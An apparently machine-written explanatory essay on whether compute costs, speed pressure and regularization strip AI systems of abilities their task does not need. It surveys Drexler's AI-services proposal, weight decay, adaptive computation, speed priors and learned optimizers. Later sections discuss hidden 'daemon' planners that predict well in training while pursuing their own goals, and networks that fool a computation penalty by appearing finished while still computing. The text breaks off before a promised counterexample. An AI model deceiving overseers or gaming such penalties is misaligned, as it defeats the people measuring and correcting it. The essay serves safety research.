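# Do compute costs, speed pressure and regularization strip AI systems of abilities their task does not need?

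## What is the claim that cost pressure makes AI services lean?

An AI service is an AI system that performs a bounded task for people or other software, such as translating a document or planning a delivery route. Much of the writing on the risks of advanced AI has instead concerned a single general-purpose agent that pursues its own goals. In 2019 K. Eric Drexler, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, proposed that a large collection of services could supply every ability people hope to get from such an agent, with no need to build one. As part of this proposal, he claimed that if developers optimize a service hard for its task and count the computing it uses as a cost, the service will lose the abilities its task does not need, making it lean rather than general.

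The claim matters for safety because the abilities removed could include those a system would need to deceive its overseers or seize resources. Such a system would have to model people, plan far ahead and know a good deal about the world. A route planner needs none of these abilities. If cost pressure reliably removes off-task abilities (things a system can do that its assigned task does not require), then ordinary commercial cost-cutting makes AI systems safer, and more so as optimization gets stronger.

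In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) called the whole collection of services "comprehensive AI services". The collection is general even though no single service has all the abilities, because some services can develop new ones to meet demands that existing services don't. These new services can include agents. Drexler argues that nothing forces the whole collection to behave as one agent, and that customers who need a car driven or a theorem proved have little reason to ask for that.

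### The race car and the bus

Drexler argues that when a task is bounded and resources are costly, optimizing an AI system harder for that task leaves it less able to do others. People who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, often treat "optimization power" as the source of the danger, because they expect a harder search for better designs to produce more capable and more alarming systems. Drexler's argument leaves open whether they are right about open-ended objectives. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers and a bus can't break the land speed record, though nobody set out to limit either vehicle, because tuning a machine for one purpose rules out design choices it would need for another. Drexler argues that efficient translation systems and efficient path planners for vehicles will likewise never do each other's tasks.

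Drexler gives no formula, but the reasoning fits in one. Suppose developers pick, out of all the systems they could build, the one with the highest score on

V − λC − μE

where V is how well the system does the assigned task, C is the computing it consumes, E is the size of its unintended effects, and λ and μ are the prices that developers put on C and E. An ability that adds nothing to V and something to C can only lower the score, so the winning system lacks it. This would hold even if nobody could read the system's internals, which is much of the appeal. Drexler expects that deep learning may stay opaque, and wants limits that do not depend on looking inside.

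The conditions are fairly demanding. Objectives must have bounds in space, time and scope, and the developers must penalize the system for both the resources it uses and its off-task effects. Bounds alone remove any reward for remote or long-term effects, so optimization doesn't encourage them, but the penalties are needed to discourage them.

Drexler calls these natural conditions for AI services. That seems fair for resource use, since somebody has to pay for the computing. A penalty on unintended effects is harder to set because the developer needs some way to measure them. Drexler suggests using a separate model that predicts what people would approve of.

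Developers may also set the price of computing above the market's to shape the system. According to Drexler, this leaves less room for perverse plans, which reach a badly specified goal by a route nobody foresaw. Planning takes computation and information, so a system that has had to economize on both may lack the means to devise such a plan. This would guard even against risks that nobody has thought of. Unlike ordinary commercial thrift, however, an inflated price is a safety measure that a developer has to choose and that a competitor can skip.

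Drexler states the claim more strongly in some places than in others. In its strong form, skills far from a system's task, such as theorem proving in a vision system, will be "reliably absent", and the optimized components of systems that develop other AI systems will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". In its weaker form, pressures on model capacity, training time and execution cost "will tend to exclude" off-task abilities, and a service may well perform tasks its developers do not know about, so long as those tasks are not "both costly and irrelevant to external objectives". This last version is the one worth testing. It allows for off-task abilities that need few resources, and for abilities that look off-task but turn out to help.

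Some of the confidence that unneeded abilities will be "reliably absent" also comes from a limit on information. Whatever computing costs, a system cannot use information that its inputs never contained, just as nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from physics alone. Cost pressure is needed to exclude an ability only if the training data could have supplied it, which is true of nearly every ability when a model trains on a large share of the internet's text.

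### What a neural network costs

Model capacity, training time and execution cost each correspond to something concrete in a neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI.

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The computer turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into numbers. It then multiplies these by weights, adds up the results and applies some simple functions, repeating these steps through many layers to produce an output. The weights store what the network has learned. Each weight takes up memory, and the largest language models have hundreds of billions of them or more.

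Training sets the weights, usually starting from random values. The computer runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are (a number called the loss), and works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the loss. It then adjusts each weight slightly in that direction and moves on to more examples, often for many thousands of rounds. This procedure is called gradient descent. No programmer writes the method the network ends up using, and that method may include surplus machinery, meaning learned computation or stored knowledge that does not improve performance on the assigned task.

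A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. A language model makes one forward pass for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, so a long answer costs more than a short one. Training is a large one-time expense, but forward passes cost money for as long as anyone uses the service.

Developers have two main ways to make a trained network cheaper to run. In pruning, they remove the weights, neurons or whole layers that seem to contribute least, then usually train the remainder a little longer to restore lost performance. In distillation, they train a student model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. Developers choose the examples used for this training, and their choice strongly influences which of the teacher's abilities the student learns. Drexler lists distillation as a control developers can use to limit how much information a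 system holds.

### Broad knowledge and compact learners

Drexler's own report shows why the translator is an awkward example of leanness. To translate anything a person might write, a system has to know something about sport, chemistry, human motives and the allusions people make. Drexler expects strong incentives to add more such knowledge as translation improves. He sees no danger in this, because the task remains bounded to taking in text and producing text, however much the system knows. A focused service can therefore have broad knowledge. This concession is sensible, but it shifts the safety argument from what a system is able to do to what it is set up to do.

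One of Drexler's illustrations points to a deeper difference between vehicles and AI systems. Google researchers trained a single network to translate between twelve pairs of languages. It had 278 million parameters, no more than the version for a single pair, and it came reasonably close to the best single-pair systems. Abilities in a network can share the same parameters, while those in a vehicle compete for weight and space. The extra languages did reduce performance slightly, but a loss that small will drive out an ability only if the optimization process is sensitive to differences of that size.

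Drexler also allows that developers may need a general system to build a lean service. Open-ended, human-like learning may be essential to general intelligence. Even if it produced opaque and troublesome agents, developers could use those agents' abilities to build compact systems that can still learn in general but lack the information, skills and goals of a dangerous agent. Extracting a skill from a trained system can be easier than learning it afresh. For a service made this way, the claim requires that extraction remove off-task abilities that the service or its parent system already had, whereas a service trained from scratch on a narrow task never had them.

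An earlier proposal describes such a procedure in detail. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, imagined a world in which AI systems can already build better AI systems, nobody understands how they work inside, commercial pressure guarantees their use, and no full solution to the control of superintelligent agents is ready. MDL stands for minimum description length, the description length of a program being the number of bits needed to write it down. Developers would tell the AI to rewrite an AI system so as to make it as small as possible, on condition that the product still passes broad tests of its ability to learn. ("Distillation" here means this rewriting. No student imitates a teacher.)

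A system reduced to a bare ability to learn would lose its vocabulary, which is bulky and easy to teach again later. It would also lose most of history and biology, and even the parts of chemistry that depend on the particular mass of the electron. Plans aimed at the outside world would be lost too, because a specific plan has to contain specific facts about the world, which the ability to learn does not need. The system would keep something like mathematics and logic. Drexler's evidence that such a learner is possible is human infants, who can learn any language but are born knowing none.

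Drexler argues that a capable enough distillation process could discard a hostile system's plans without finding them, even though the system might hide them in structures that the task depends on. The process can build new, compact structures that do the same job, and "Needlessly complex structures need not be understood to be discarded." Developers would then use audited material to teach each copy of the stripped-down learner one specialty, and could distil each copy again, testing it only on that specialty. This second round can even remove the ability to learn.

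Two features of this scheme limit how far it applies to ordinary cost pressure. The first round of shrinking produces a general learner because the tests require general learning; pressure on size removes whatever the tests do not check and does not inherently favor narrow systems. The optimizer doing the shrinking is also superintelligent and can rebuild a system from scratch, which is very different from pruning the least useful weights. Drexler also acknowledged that the techniques cannot ensure safety in themselves, since someone could assemble safe specialists into a system with effectively unconstrained abilities.

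### After large language models

The 2019 report came out shortly before GPT-2, an early large language model from OpenAI. Such models learn to predict the next token in huge amounts of text, and in the process they gain many abilities that nobody trained individually.

This weakened the case for building a separate system for each task. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, illustrates why with invented figures. If automating each task separately cost $1 trillion, firms would work through the economy slowly, starting with the most profitable tasks. If instead one general model cost $999 billion and adapting it to each task cost another $1 billion, almost everything would be cheap to automate once the model existed. Real development has followed the second pattern. Firms train a foundation model on very broad data and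 then fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples of a particular task.

According to the post, firms would still want specialists because general models cost more to run. After fine-tuning a general model, a firm will want to compress it as much as it can while keeping performance acceptable. A translation model would lose its breadth, but a model doing a chief executive's job would keep it because the job needs it. On this view, cost pressure acts late, by removing abilities from a general model. Services would also be built from a few shared general models and could inherit their faults.

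In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler (2025) keeps his main idea but changes the emphasis. He concedes having had "no idea of the potential strength and generality" of language models, and makes a new argument for specialists based on the cost of training. Training compute grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, and the best number of tokens grows in proportion to the parameters, so cost rises roughly with the square of model size. The budget for one model of 500 billion parameters would pay for 100 models of 50 billion, or 10,000 models of 5 billion. Together, these smaller models would have 10 or 100 times as many parameters as the large one, and each would be far cheaper to run.

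That sum counts only computing, as Drexler points out. Somebody also has to decide where a specialist would be useful, assemble its training data and judge its output, and something has to coordinate the specialists. This work made bigger general models "the path of least resistance". Drexler expects AI assistance to reduce the work.

Large models remain in this picture as coordinators that interpret requests and assign the work, so generality becomes one specialty among others. This is an argument about which systems people will choose to build, whereas the 2019 argument was about what optimization does to the inside of a system. The 2019 argument offers little reassurance about the coordinators, because their task requires breadth and there is no cost reason to remove it. Drexler suggests controlling them by filtering their training data and giving them selective access to outside resources.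 These measures work by withholding information and don't depend on cost pressure.

The most recent restatements return to bounded tasks. For such tasks, Drexler writes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, from around the end of 2025, optimization means "minimizing—not maximizing—resource consumption". Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, adds that evolution selected whole organisms for survival, while AI development selects parameters, network designs and training methods for usefulness, so we should not expect a drive to survive by default. The essay heavily qualifies this, since language models learn from text by and about people who value their own existence and pursue power, and can reproduce those patterns when the context prompts them.

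### Four steps

Drexler presents the claim as a single inference, but it has four parts, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

1. Off-task abilities cost something.
2. The optimization process registers that cost.
3. The cheapest way to do the task leaves those abilities out.
4. What it leaves out includes what would be dangerous.

An extra ability burdens an AI system if it takes up weights, computation or training time that could have gone to the task. The burden is clear in a race car, where extra parts slow the car, but it may be close to zero in a network whose abilities share weights, such as Google's translator for twelve language pairs.

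A real compute cost can also have no influence on what the network learns. Gradient descent reduces the loss, which doesn't normally include the cost of computing. Developers can take that cost into account when they choose the network's size and when they prune it after training. The race car analogy leaves out the separate question of whether the cost affects anything between those two steps.

Drexler assumes that the solution that needs the fewest resources is narrow, but a compact general method can take less space than a long list of special cases, much as the rules of arithmetic take less space than a table of every sum. A general method can also do things nobody asked of it. When an ability disappears from a system's behaviour, compression might have deleted it from the weights or left it there unused.

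Even a perfectly lean system keeps the abilities its task requires, and this is the weakest point in the argument that leanness makes AI safer. A model that predicts human writing needs to be able to model people who lie or scheme, and even high compute costs won't remove that ability without making its predictions worse. Similarly, an efficient system for finding software flaws will be very good at finding them for anyone who uses it, including attackers.

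## Which costs does training charge a model for?

The loss that gradient descent reduces normally leaves out the amount of computation, and adding a term for it would make no difference for an ordinary network. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, and computing its output takes 16 million multiplications. That number stays the same if half the weights are zero, because a chip normally carries out multiplications by zero like any others. Suppose one network uses all its weights for translation, while another of the same shape gives a tenth of them to chess, which its users never ask for. Both do the same amount of arithmetic on every forward pass, so C in the formula V − λC − μE is the same for both and doesn't affect which one scores higher. The chess weights lower the second network's score only if they interfere with translation.

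A fixed design limits running time. A network with 60 layers has 60 successive steps to turn an input into an output, so it can't run a method that needs 61. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues describe this as an implicit penalty on time in their posts on *Risks from Learned Optimization*. But the limit only rules out methods that need too many steps. Among those that fit, a method that needs 20 steps scores no better than one that needs 60.

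Some costs affect training directly because they change the loss or the reward. Others matter only to the developer, when choosing a design or comparing finished models. Training can make much finer changes than the developer can, because gradient descent adjusts each of billions of weights thousands of times, while a developer compares perhaps a few dozen whole models. The developer can notice that a model half the size translates almost as well, but not that one small mechanism inside it is wasted.

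### Limited room, shared

Compute costs affect a model most plainly through its size. The developer fixes the number of parameters before training, usually with the budget in mind, and gradient descent then has to "squeeze out" as much performance as it can, as Hubinger and colleagues put it. The budget thus affects gradient descent by limiting the number of parameters. Abilities the task does not need then compete with the task for those parameters.

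A language model has limited room for knowledge. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports controlled experiments in which models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters would hold roughly 250 megabytes.

Neural networks store many more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the network tracks, such as "this text is in French". Features therefore compete less for room than they would if each neuron could store only one. The activity of a layer with m neurons is a list of m numbers, or a point in a space with m dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space. At most m directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular.

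Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied this with a toy network in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. The network compresses many features, some common and some rare, into m numbers and is trained to reconstruct them. It can store the m most common features perfectly and drop the rest, or store nearly all of them in overlapping directions, so that each active feature adds a little noise to the readings of the others. The typical overlap is about 1/√m, and up to about m²/2 directions can overlap this little. A layer 4,000 neurons wide could therefore hold about eight million features with a typical overlap of about 0.016.

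Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Treating each vocabulary token as a feature, they found the crowded solution in all of them.

Superposition weakens the pressure to remove unneeded abilities, because a model can add a feature without losing another. The added feature interferes with the others only when it is active, so one that the task almost never activates does almost no harm to performance. The small loss of quality in Google's twelve-pair translator is consistent with this. Tokens are much simpler than an ability such as planning, however, which might need large parts of several layers, so the toy model may understate how strongly larger mechanisms compete for capacity.

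When training has to drop some features, it drops rare ones first, and how rare a feature is depends on the training data. If a firm trains a model on the open web and sells it as a translator, training favors chess ability because it helps the model predict web pages about chess, even though the buyer has no interest in chess.

### Penalties on weights

Developers can also charge for weights directly, by adding a penalty to the loss. This is one kind of regularization, the general name for additions to training that favor simpler or smaller solutions. Three penalties matter here:

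- Weight decay: loss + (λ/2) Σ wᵢ²
- L1 penalty: loss + λ Σ |wᵢ|
- Group lasso: loss + λ Σ √n_g ‖w_g‖

wᵢ is one weight, and λ is again a penalty strength that the developer sets, this time for weights. In group lasso, the developer first sorts the weights into groups, for example one group for each neuron's weights. n_g is the number of weights in a group, and ‖w_g‖ is the group's length, the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

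Weight decay shrinks each weight in proportion to its size. At every step, gradient descent computes

new w = (1 − ηλ) × w − η × (gradient of the loss)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. If the task never uses a weight, the gradient is zero and only the shrinking remains. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, each step multiplies the weight by 0.99997. It halves in about 23,000 steps and falls to 5% of its starting value in 100,000, but never quite reaches zero. (In practice developers lower the learning rate as training goes on, so the decay slows.)

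If a weight also serves a useful feature, the gradient pushes it back up as fast as decay pulls it down. A very small push is enough under AdamW, which *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) describes as the standard optimizer for language models. AdamW divides each gradient by its own recent typical size, so the update depends on how consistently the examples push in one direction, not on how hard they push. It doesn't rescale the decay this way, which is why the decay is called "decoupled". For a weight of 0.02 and λ = 0.1, decay removes 0.002η per step, while a perfectly consistent gradient would add about η. A push one five-hundredth as strong is therefore enough to hold the weight in place. Training on the task thus also maintains an off-task ability that shares the task's weights.

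The L1 penalty shrinks every weight by a fixed amount at each step, however small the weight is. At the same settings, under plain gradient descent with a rule that stops weights at zero, an unused weight of 0.02 reaches zero in under 700 steps. L1 also keeps a weight at zero unless moving it away from zero would reduce the loss faster than it increases the penalty. This makes L1 closer to what Drexler needs, since it removes weights that help a little as well as those that don't help at all. But the zeros are scattered through the network, so they save little computation on ordinary chips.

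Group lasso applies the same logic to groups of weights. An unused neuron's weights shrink to zero together, so the developer can delete the neuron, which makes the network smaller and reduces the compute each forward pass needs. Researchers have therefore used it to try to extract specialized models from general ones. The method keeps neurons that serve both the task and something else.

Gradient descent responds to all three penalties, but they apply to the model's parameters, not to the amount of arithmetic it performs. Even group lasso reduces arithmetic only when the developer removes the empty neurons.

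### What weight decay does in language models

Of these penalties, language model developers routinely use only weight decay. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes λ = 0.1 as a kind of default. The evidence suggests that weight decay removes rather little at that strength.

Weight decay may serve mainly to raise the effective learning rate. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained a language model of 124 million parameters in nearly a single pass through its data. Decay shrinks the weights, which makes each training step larger in proportion to them. When the researchers switched decay off and adjusted the learning rate to compensate, the loss followed the same course throughout training. Decay still helped prevent breakdowns when the computer stored numbers at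 low precision, but it did not limit what the model could hold.

Later results are mixed on whether weight decay improves prediction. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), billion-parameter models that saw 96 billion tokens once learned faster without decay. Decay helped only when the data repeated many times. *AlphaDecay* (2025) reports better predictions with decay in models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters. Neither result shows whether decay removes abilities.

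Han and colleagues come closer to answering that question. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay and measured the rank of the matrices in attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens. Rank is roughly the number of independent patterns a matrix can pick out. At the default setting, the rank was close to its maximum. Decay ten times stronger roughly halved the rank of the matrix that determines which tokens attend to which, but barely changed the rank of the matrix that determines what information they pass on.

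Models trained with more than the default weight decay also generally did better after fine-tuning on reasoning, language understanding and safety, sometimes even when they had been slightly worse at predicting text beforehand. This is some evidence against the idea that pressure on weights will produce narrow systems. The strongly decayed models also overfitted their training data less, so decay may have removed memorized detail and left reusable structure. In 2015, Drexler imagined an extreme version of this, a learner that loses its vocabulary but can still learn any language.

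Models do lose things that training stops rewarding. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) describes an experiment that showed OLMo-7B, an open model, questions from several benchmarks four times each partway through its training. Its accuracy on them rose by an average of 17 percentage points. After another 25,000 steps of ordinary training, the model had lost 87% of that gain. The paper also calculates how much of each early update survives weight decay, which multiplies the model's weights by (1 − ηλ) at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. In OLMo-7B, updates from the first 40% of training had decayed to almost nothing by the end. In Llama 3 405B, a much larger model from Meta, the same was true of updates from the first 10%, assuming the default weight decay.

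Weight decay doesn't explain all of the forgetting, though. In a smaller model, the researchers found that forgetting was faster than the calculated decay and happened even with decay switched off. It also stopped before it was complete when they kept repeating the same data. New learning seems to overwrite old learning with or without weight decay. Benchmark questions are also isolated items, whereas training keeps renewing a skill that helps with many documents.

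Much stronger decay can simplify a network, at least a small one. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026), decay at λ = 0.8 shrank a small model's attention weights and lined up many of their rows in the same directions, leaving the network with fewer distinct parts. In the toy network of Liu and colleagues, strong decay removed the rare features and left only about as many features as neurons. Drexler's argument requires this kind of pruning, but the open language models remained crowded.

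### Networks that vary their running time

A penalty on running time can influence gradient descent only if running time can vary. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) let a network process the same input repeatedly before answering. The network produces a halting value between 0 and 1 after each step and stops when the values add up to at least 0.99. Its output is an average over the steps, weighted by the halting values, except that the last step gets whatever weight remains.

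The "ponder cost" is N + R, where N is the number of steps and R is the weight left for the last one. With halting values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the network stops after three steps, R is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and the cost is 3.3. N jumps by whole steps, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow, but R changes smoothly. Raising the early halting values lowers R, and once the first two reach 0.99 between them the third step vanishes. Training then minimizes

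loss + τ × (total ponder cost)

with τ as the price of time. This is Drexler's λC, written into the loss. It prices serial steps, and gradient descent responds.

Graves found that without a time penalty, a network tends to use as many steps as it can on every input, since extra steps help avoid errors and aren't penalized. With the penalty, networks learned to stop well short of the 100-step limit. On a test that asks whether a string of up to 64 digits contains an odd number of ones, an ordinary network got almost 40% wrong, little better than guessing, while adaptive networks with a low enough penalty averaged under 5%. But the results depended heavily on the penalty's weight, τ, and Graves had no principled way to choose it without knowing how to weigh computation time against errors.

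Graves also tried an alternative version that penalized the expected number of steps. Networks learned to set the first halting value just below the threshold, which made them appear nearly finished. They then kept computing and made the numbers in the final step so large that it still dominated the average. The measured computation fell while the real computation continued. A developer who penalizes computation has to measure it correctly, or gradient descent will exploit the error. *PonderNet* (2021), which proposed a replacement, also criticized the original method because the penalty's gradient reaches the network only through the last step.

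Most current models that vary their computation are trained under weaker pressure than this, or none. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many alternative subnetworks, called experts, and a small router picks a few for each token. Qwen3-Next, an Alibaba model, uses 10 of 512, according to *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025). This saves a great deal of arithmetic, but the developer chose how many experts to use, and gradient descent learns only which ones. A fixed number gives easy and hard tokens the same arithmetic, according to a survey, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026).

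LongCat-Flash, a Chinese model, varies the computation each token gets by including experts that do nothing. In a test in the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), a model with these experts used between 4.2 billion and 7 billion parameters per token and predicted text better than one that always used 6 billion. But a controller, which *ID Balancing* (2026) compares with its own method, keeps adjusting the router so that average computation stays on target. The router can therefore move arithmetic from easy tokens to hard ones but can't reduce the total. Much as with model size, the developer sets the amount of arithmetic, and gradient descent only affects how the model uses it.

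Early-exit networks stop partway through their layers when the answer looks settled. Recurrent-depth or "looped" language models combine this idea with Graves's repeated steps by running the same block of layers several times. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters that lets users choose the number of loops. Each extra loop requires another full pass through the block and adds delay, according to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026).

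The Ouro models of Zhu and colleagues run up to four loops, and a gate determines when they exit. If the gate is trained only to predict text, it ends up always selecting the last loop. Later loops predict slightly better, so the gate selects them more often, which gives them more training and makes them better still. To prevent this, the researchers added a training term that rewards spreading exits evenly across the loops. They deliberately designed it not to reward early exits more than late ones.

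Training takes compute cost into account only in a second stage, which freezes the language model and trains just the gate to continue if another loop would reduce the loss by more than about 0.005. The gate learns when to stop running the model, but because the model's weights are frozen, this cost can't remove abilities the task does not need.

The gate also saved no computation at first. Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) showed in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* that Ouro's code ran all four loops for every token regardless of the gate, because later tokens might need stored results from each loop. Letting those tokens use the deepest results available instead cut arithmetic and memory by up to 30% with little or no loss of performance. They also found that nearly all tokens left after the second or third loop and essentially none after the first. They attribute this to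 the even-spreading term, which applied to each token separately and so discouraged the gate from treating easy and hard tokens differently. In *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026), a working method of varying the depth beat a fixed number of loops at every average depth tested.

### Charging by the token

Many language models now write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The length of this text is a reasonable measure of how much compute a model uses to run, and it can vary without any change to the network's design.

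Developers often train this reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. To discourage long outputs, they can set the reward to

correctness − α × (number of tokens)

where α is the price of a token. If one correct answer takes 2,000 tokens and another takes 800, training favors the shorter. Gradient descent responds to this cost. However, the penalty counts forward passes and ignores what happens inside them, so a model might save tokens by dropping useless steps or by doing the same work silently in its layers.

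A length penalty also applies only to what a model does. An unused ability adds no tokens, just as it adds no loops to a looped model and no steps to Graves's network. Penalties on running time can reduce irrelevant computation, but only a penalty on parameters affects an ability the model doesn't use.

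## Does a penalty on running time rule out surplus machinery?

Real training penalizes running time weakly, late or not at all. Theorists have asked what would happen if the penalty applied in full. Suppose a search could examine every possible program that does the task and return the one with the lowest total penalty, part of which is for running time. Drexler's argument is most likely to hold in this case, because an unneeded mechanism could not survive merely because gradient descent failed to remove it. Even then, whether surplus machinery is ruled out depends on how heavily the penalty weights running time and on whether the chosen program does some searching of its own.

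### Length plus the logarithm of time

The mathematician Leonid Levin proposed a measure of complexity that counts both the length of a program and its running time. For a string of bits x,

Kt(x) = the smallest value, over all programs p that print x, of |p| + log₂ t(p, x)

where |p| is the program's length in bits and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes to print x.

Suppose two programs print the same string, and each is scored by adding the base-2 logarithm of its running time to its length, with lower scores preferred. The first is 1,000 bits long and takes a million steps, so it scores about 1,000 + 20 = 1,020. The second is 980 bits long and takes a billion steps, so it scores about 980 + 30 = 1,010. The second program is preferred, although it runs a thousand times as long. Each doubling of running time adds only one bit to the score, so a program that is 100 bits shorter can run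 2¹⁰⁰ times as long and still score the same. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has noted that this comes close to ignoring speed and simply preferring short programs.

Jürgen Schmidhuber built a "speed prior" on the same idea. A prior is a set of probabilities that someone assigns before seeing any data, and this one gives high probability to strings that short, fast programs can print. Schmidhuber introduced it in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), which is about what sort of universe we should expect to live in if a programmer with limited resources is computing all universes. He published it separately as *The Speed Prior* (2002).

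Coin tosses can generate the prior. The number of tosses i needed to get heads sets a time limit of 2ⁱ computing steps. A program whose bits also come from coin tosses then runs, and the limit halves each time the program reads another bit. A long program is therefore penalized twice for its length, because each bit has to come up right by chance and also halves the time available.

In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) showed that under Schmidhuber's original speed prior, a program of length |p| that takes t steps adds 2^(−2|p|)/t to the probability of its output, up to a constant factor. They also proposed a variant that follows Kt directly, in which the program adds 2^(−|p|)/t. The billion-step program above gets about a thousand times the weight of the million-step one in the variant, and about a billion times the weight in Schmidhuber's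 original.

The name makes more sense for long outputs, because a program's length stays fixed while its running time grows with the amount it prints. Suppose one program needs n steps to print n symbols and another, 20 bits shorter, needs n² steps. Under the variant, the shorter program becomes less probable than the longer one after about a million symbols. More generally, Schmidhuber proved for the original, and Filan and colleagues for their variant, that as the output grows, programs whose running time grows faster than that of a known fast program contribute a share of the probability that approaches zero.

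They also showed that the variant predicts well. If some program can generate a sequence in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length), the number of wrong predictions grows only with the logarithm of the length. But no polynomial-time method can compute the predictions, even approximately. If one existed, a program could use it to generate, also in polynomial time, a sequence in which every term is the opposite of the prediction. The predictor would then be wrong every time, which contradicts the logarithmic limit on its errors.

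These results are about how running time grows, so they don't rule out a program that wastes a constant fraction of its time. A program that spent half its time plotting against its owner would take twice as long as an honest program of the same length, which would add one bit to its score on Levin's measure.

### Harsher ways to charge

Writers on AI alignment usually use "speed prior" in a harsher sense. They imagine training that picks, out of all the systems that do a task equally well, the one that computes least. Some measure computation by the number of steps a program takes on its slowest input, and others by its average number of steps over the training inputs.

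Colognese (2022), in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, explains why it matters whether running time is capped or penalized on average. A cap that allows enough time for the hardest input leaves spare time on every easier one, which a program can use for anything. A penalty on the average applies to every input. An ordinary fixed-depth network has only a cap, while Graves's ponder cost and a per-token penalty act on the average.

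A third way is to count the gates in a boolean circuit, a fixed arrangement of logic gates without loops. Each gate operates once per input, so the number of gates measures both the circuit's size and the work it does. Ordinary neural networks are similar in this respect, so searching for the smallest circuit is much like searching for the smallest network.

If someone could remove a gate from the smallest circuit without hurting its performance, that circuit wouldn't have been the smallest. In this sense, a strict enough penalty rules out surplus machinery by definition. But it is still an open question whether the way of doing a task that uses the least computation might include machinery that nobody wanted.

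### Programs that search

The machinery these writers worry about most is a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, which is a trained model that itself searches among options for those that score well on some objective. An example would be a model that had learned to play chess by comparing possible lines of play. A learned optimizer's objective might differ from the one its developers trained it on, and it would then use its skill at searching to pursue the wrong goal.

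Hubinger and colleagues hypothesized in 2019 that penalizing description length favors learned optimizers, while penalizing running time disfavors them. A search procedure can specify many good actions in a short description, but it has to repeat its work each time the model runs. A penalty on running time should therefore favor working out rules of thumb during training and storing them in the weights. They also expected the advantage of search to depend on the task. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but the best chess and Go programs use search.

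They sketched a model of this. Say that training has P units of effort to spend, and that it uses f(x) of them to build a searcher that supplies x units of effort of its own each time it runs. The rest goes into tuning the model's fixed habits. If the model will face N kinds of situation, each needing different behavior, the tuning has to cover all of them. Each kind of situation then gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

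Suppose each unit of search ability takes ten units of training effort, so that f(x) = 10x. Each unit then changes the total for a situation by 1 − 10/N. Search therefore lowers the total when there is only one kind of situation and raises it when there are more than ten, with the gain per unit growing as the number of kinds increases.

The model includes no penalty for running time, but one can be added. If the time taken by each unit of search lowers performance by half a unit, the gain from search becomes 0.5 − 10/N, which is positive only when N, the number of kinds of situation, is more than 20. A moderate time penalty therefore raises the amount of variety needed to make search worthwhile. Only a penalty that cancels the whole benefit of search would rule it out at every level of variety.

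This is fairly reassuring about Drexler's services, since a bounded task involves few kinds of situation, but less so about a general model that has to deal with whatever its users type. Hubinger and colleagues suggested restricting tasks to avoid learned optimizers, and gave a collection of separate AI services as an example.

A penalty on running time as light as Levin's does hardly anything to rule out surplus machinery. Christiano has illustrated this with a 1,000-bit program that does some task. Another program could contain only a short test for success and a procedure that tries every possible program until one passes. This saves the 1,000 bits, but the search has to try about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, which adds about 1,000 to the logarithm of the running time. Blind search therefore scores slightly worse than the direct program on Levin's measure. If a cleverer search needs only 2⁵⁰⁰ steps,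 it adds only about 500 and scores much better than the direct program. Practical learning methods are far cleverer than blind search, so the program that scores best on a hard task with a short test may well be a learner.

### Can the smallest circuit contain a hostile planner?

Christiano (2018), in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?*, asked whether a harsher penalty, selecting purely for efficient computation, would exclude "daemons", and suspected that it would. A daemon here is a hidden planner that predicts well during training because doing so serves its own goals, and that may stop predicting well once circumstances change.

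Intuitively, if a daemon concludes by reasoning that it should predict well, a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and just predict well. The smaller circuit would also be unable to decide otherwise. This is Drexler's argument applied to motives, with the reasoning about whether to cooperate as the surplus part.

Turning the intuition into a proof is hard. The obvious method is to show how to remove the daemon from any circuit that contains one. But the useful computation and the daemon's computation might be tangled together, or even deliberately scrambled as in cryptography, so that no efficient procedure could separate them. A smaller circuit might exist even if nobody could derive it from the larger one. Pruning a real network is difficult for the same reason, though less so. The conjecture also has to exclude some problems, since a circuit that predicts a scheming person may have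 to reproduce the scheming. Christiano considered the question useful as a clean case to think about, but didn't think it mattered much in itself, because realistic training methods strongly favor simplicity.

A year later Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, offered a counterexample. It goes like this:

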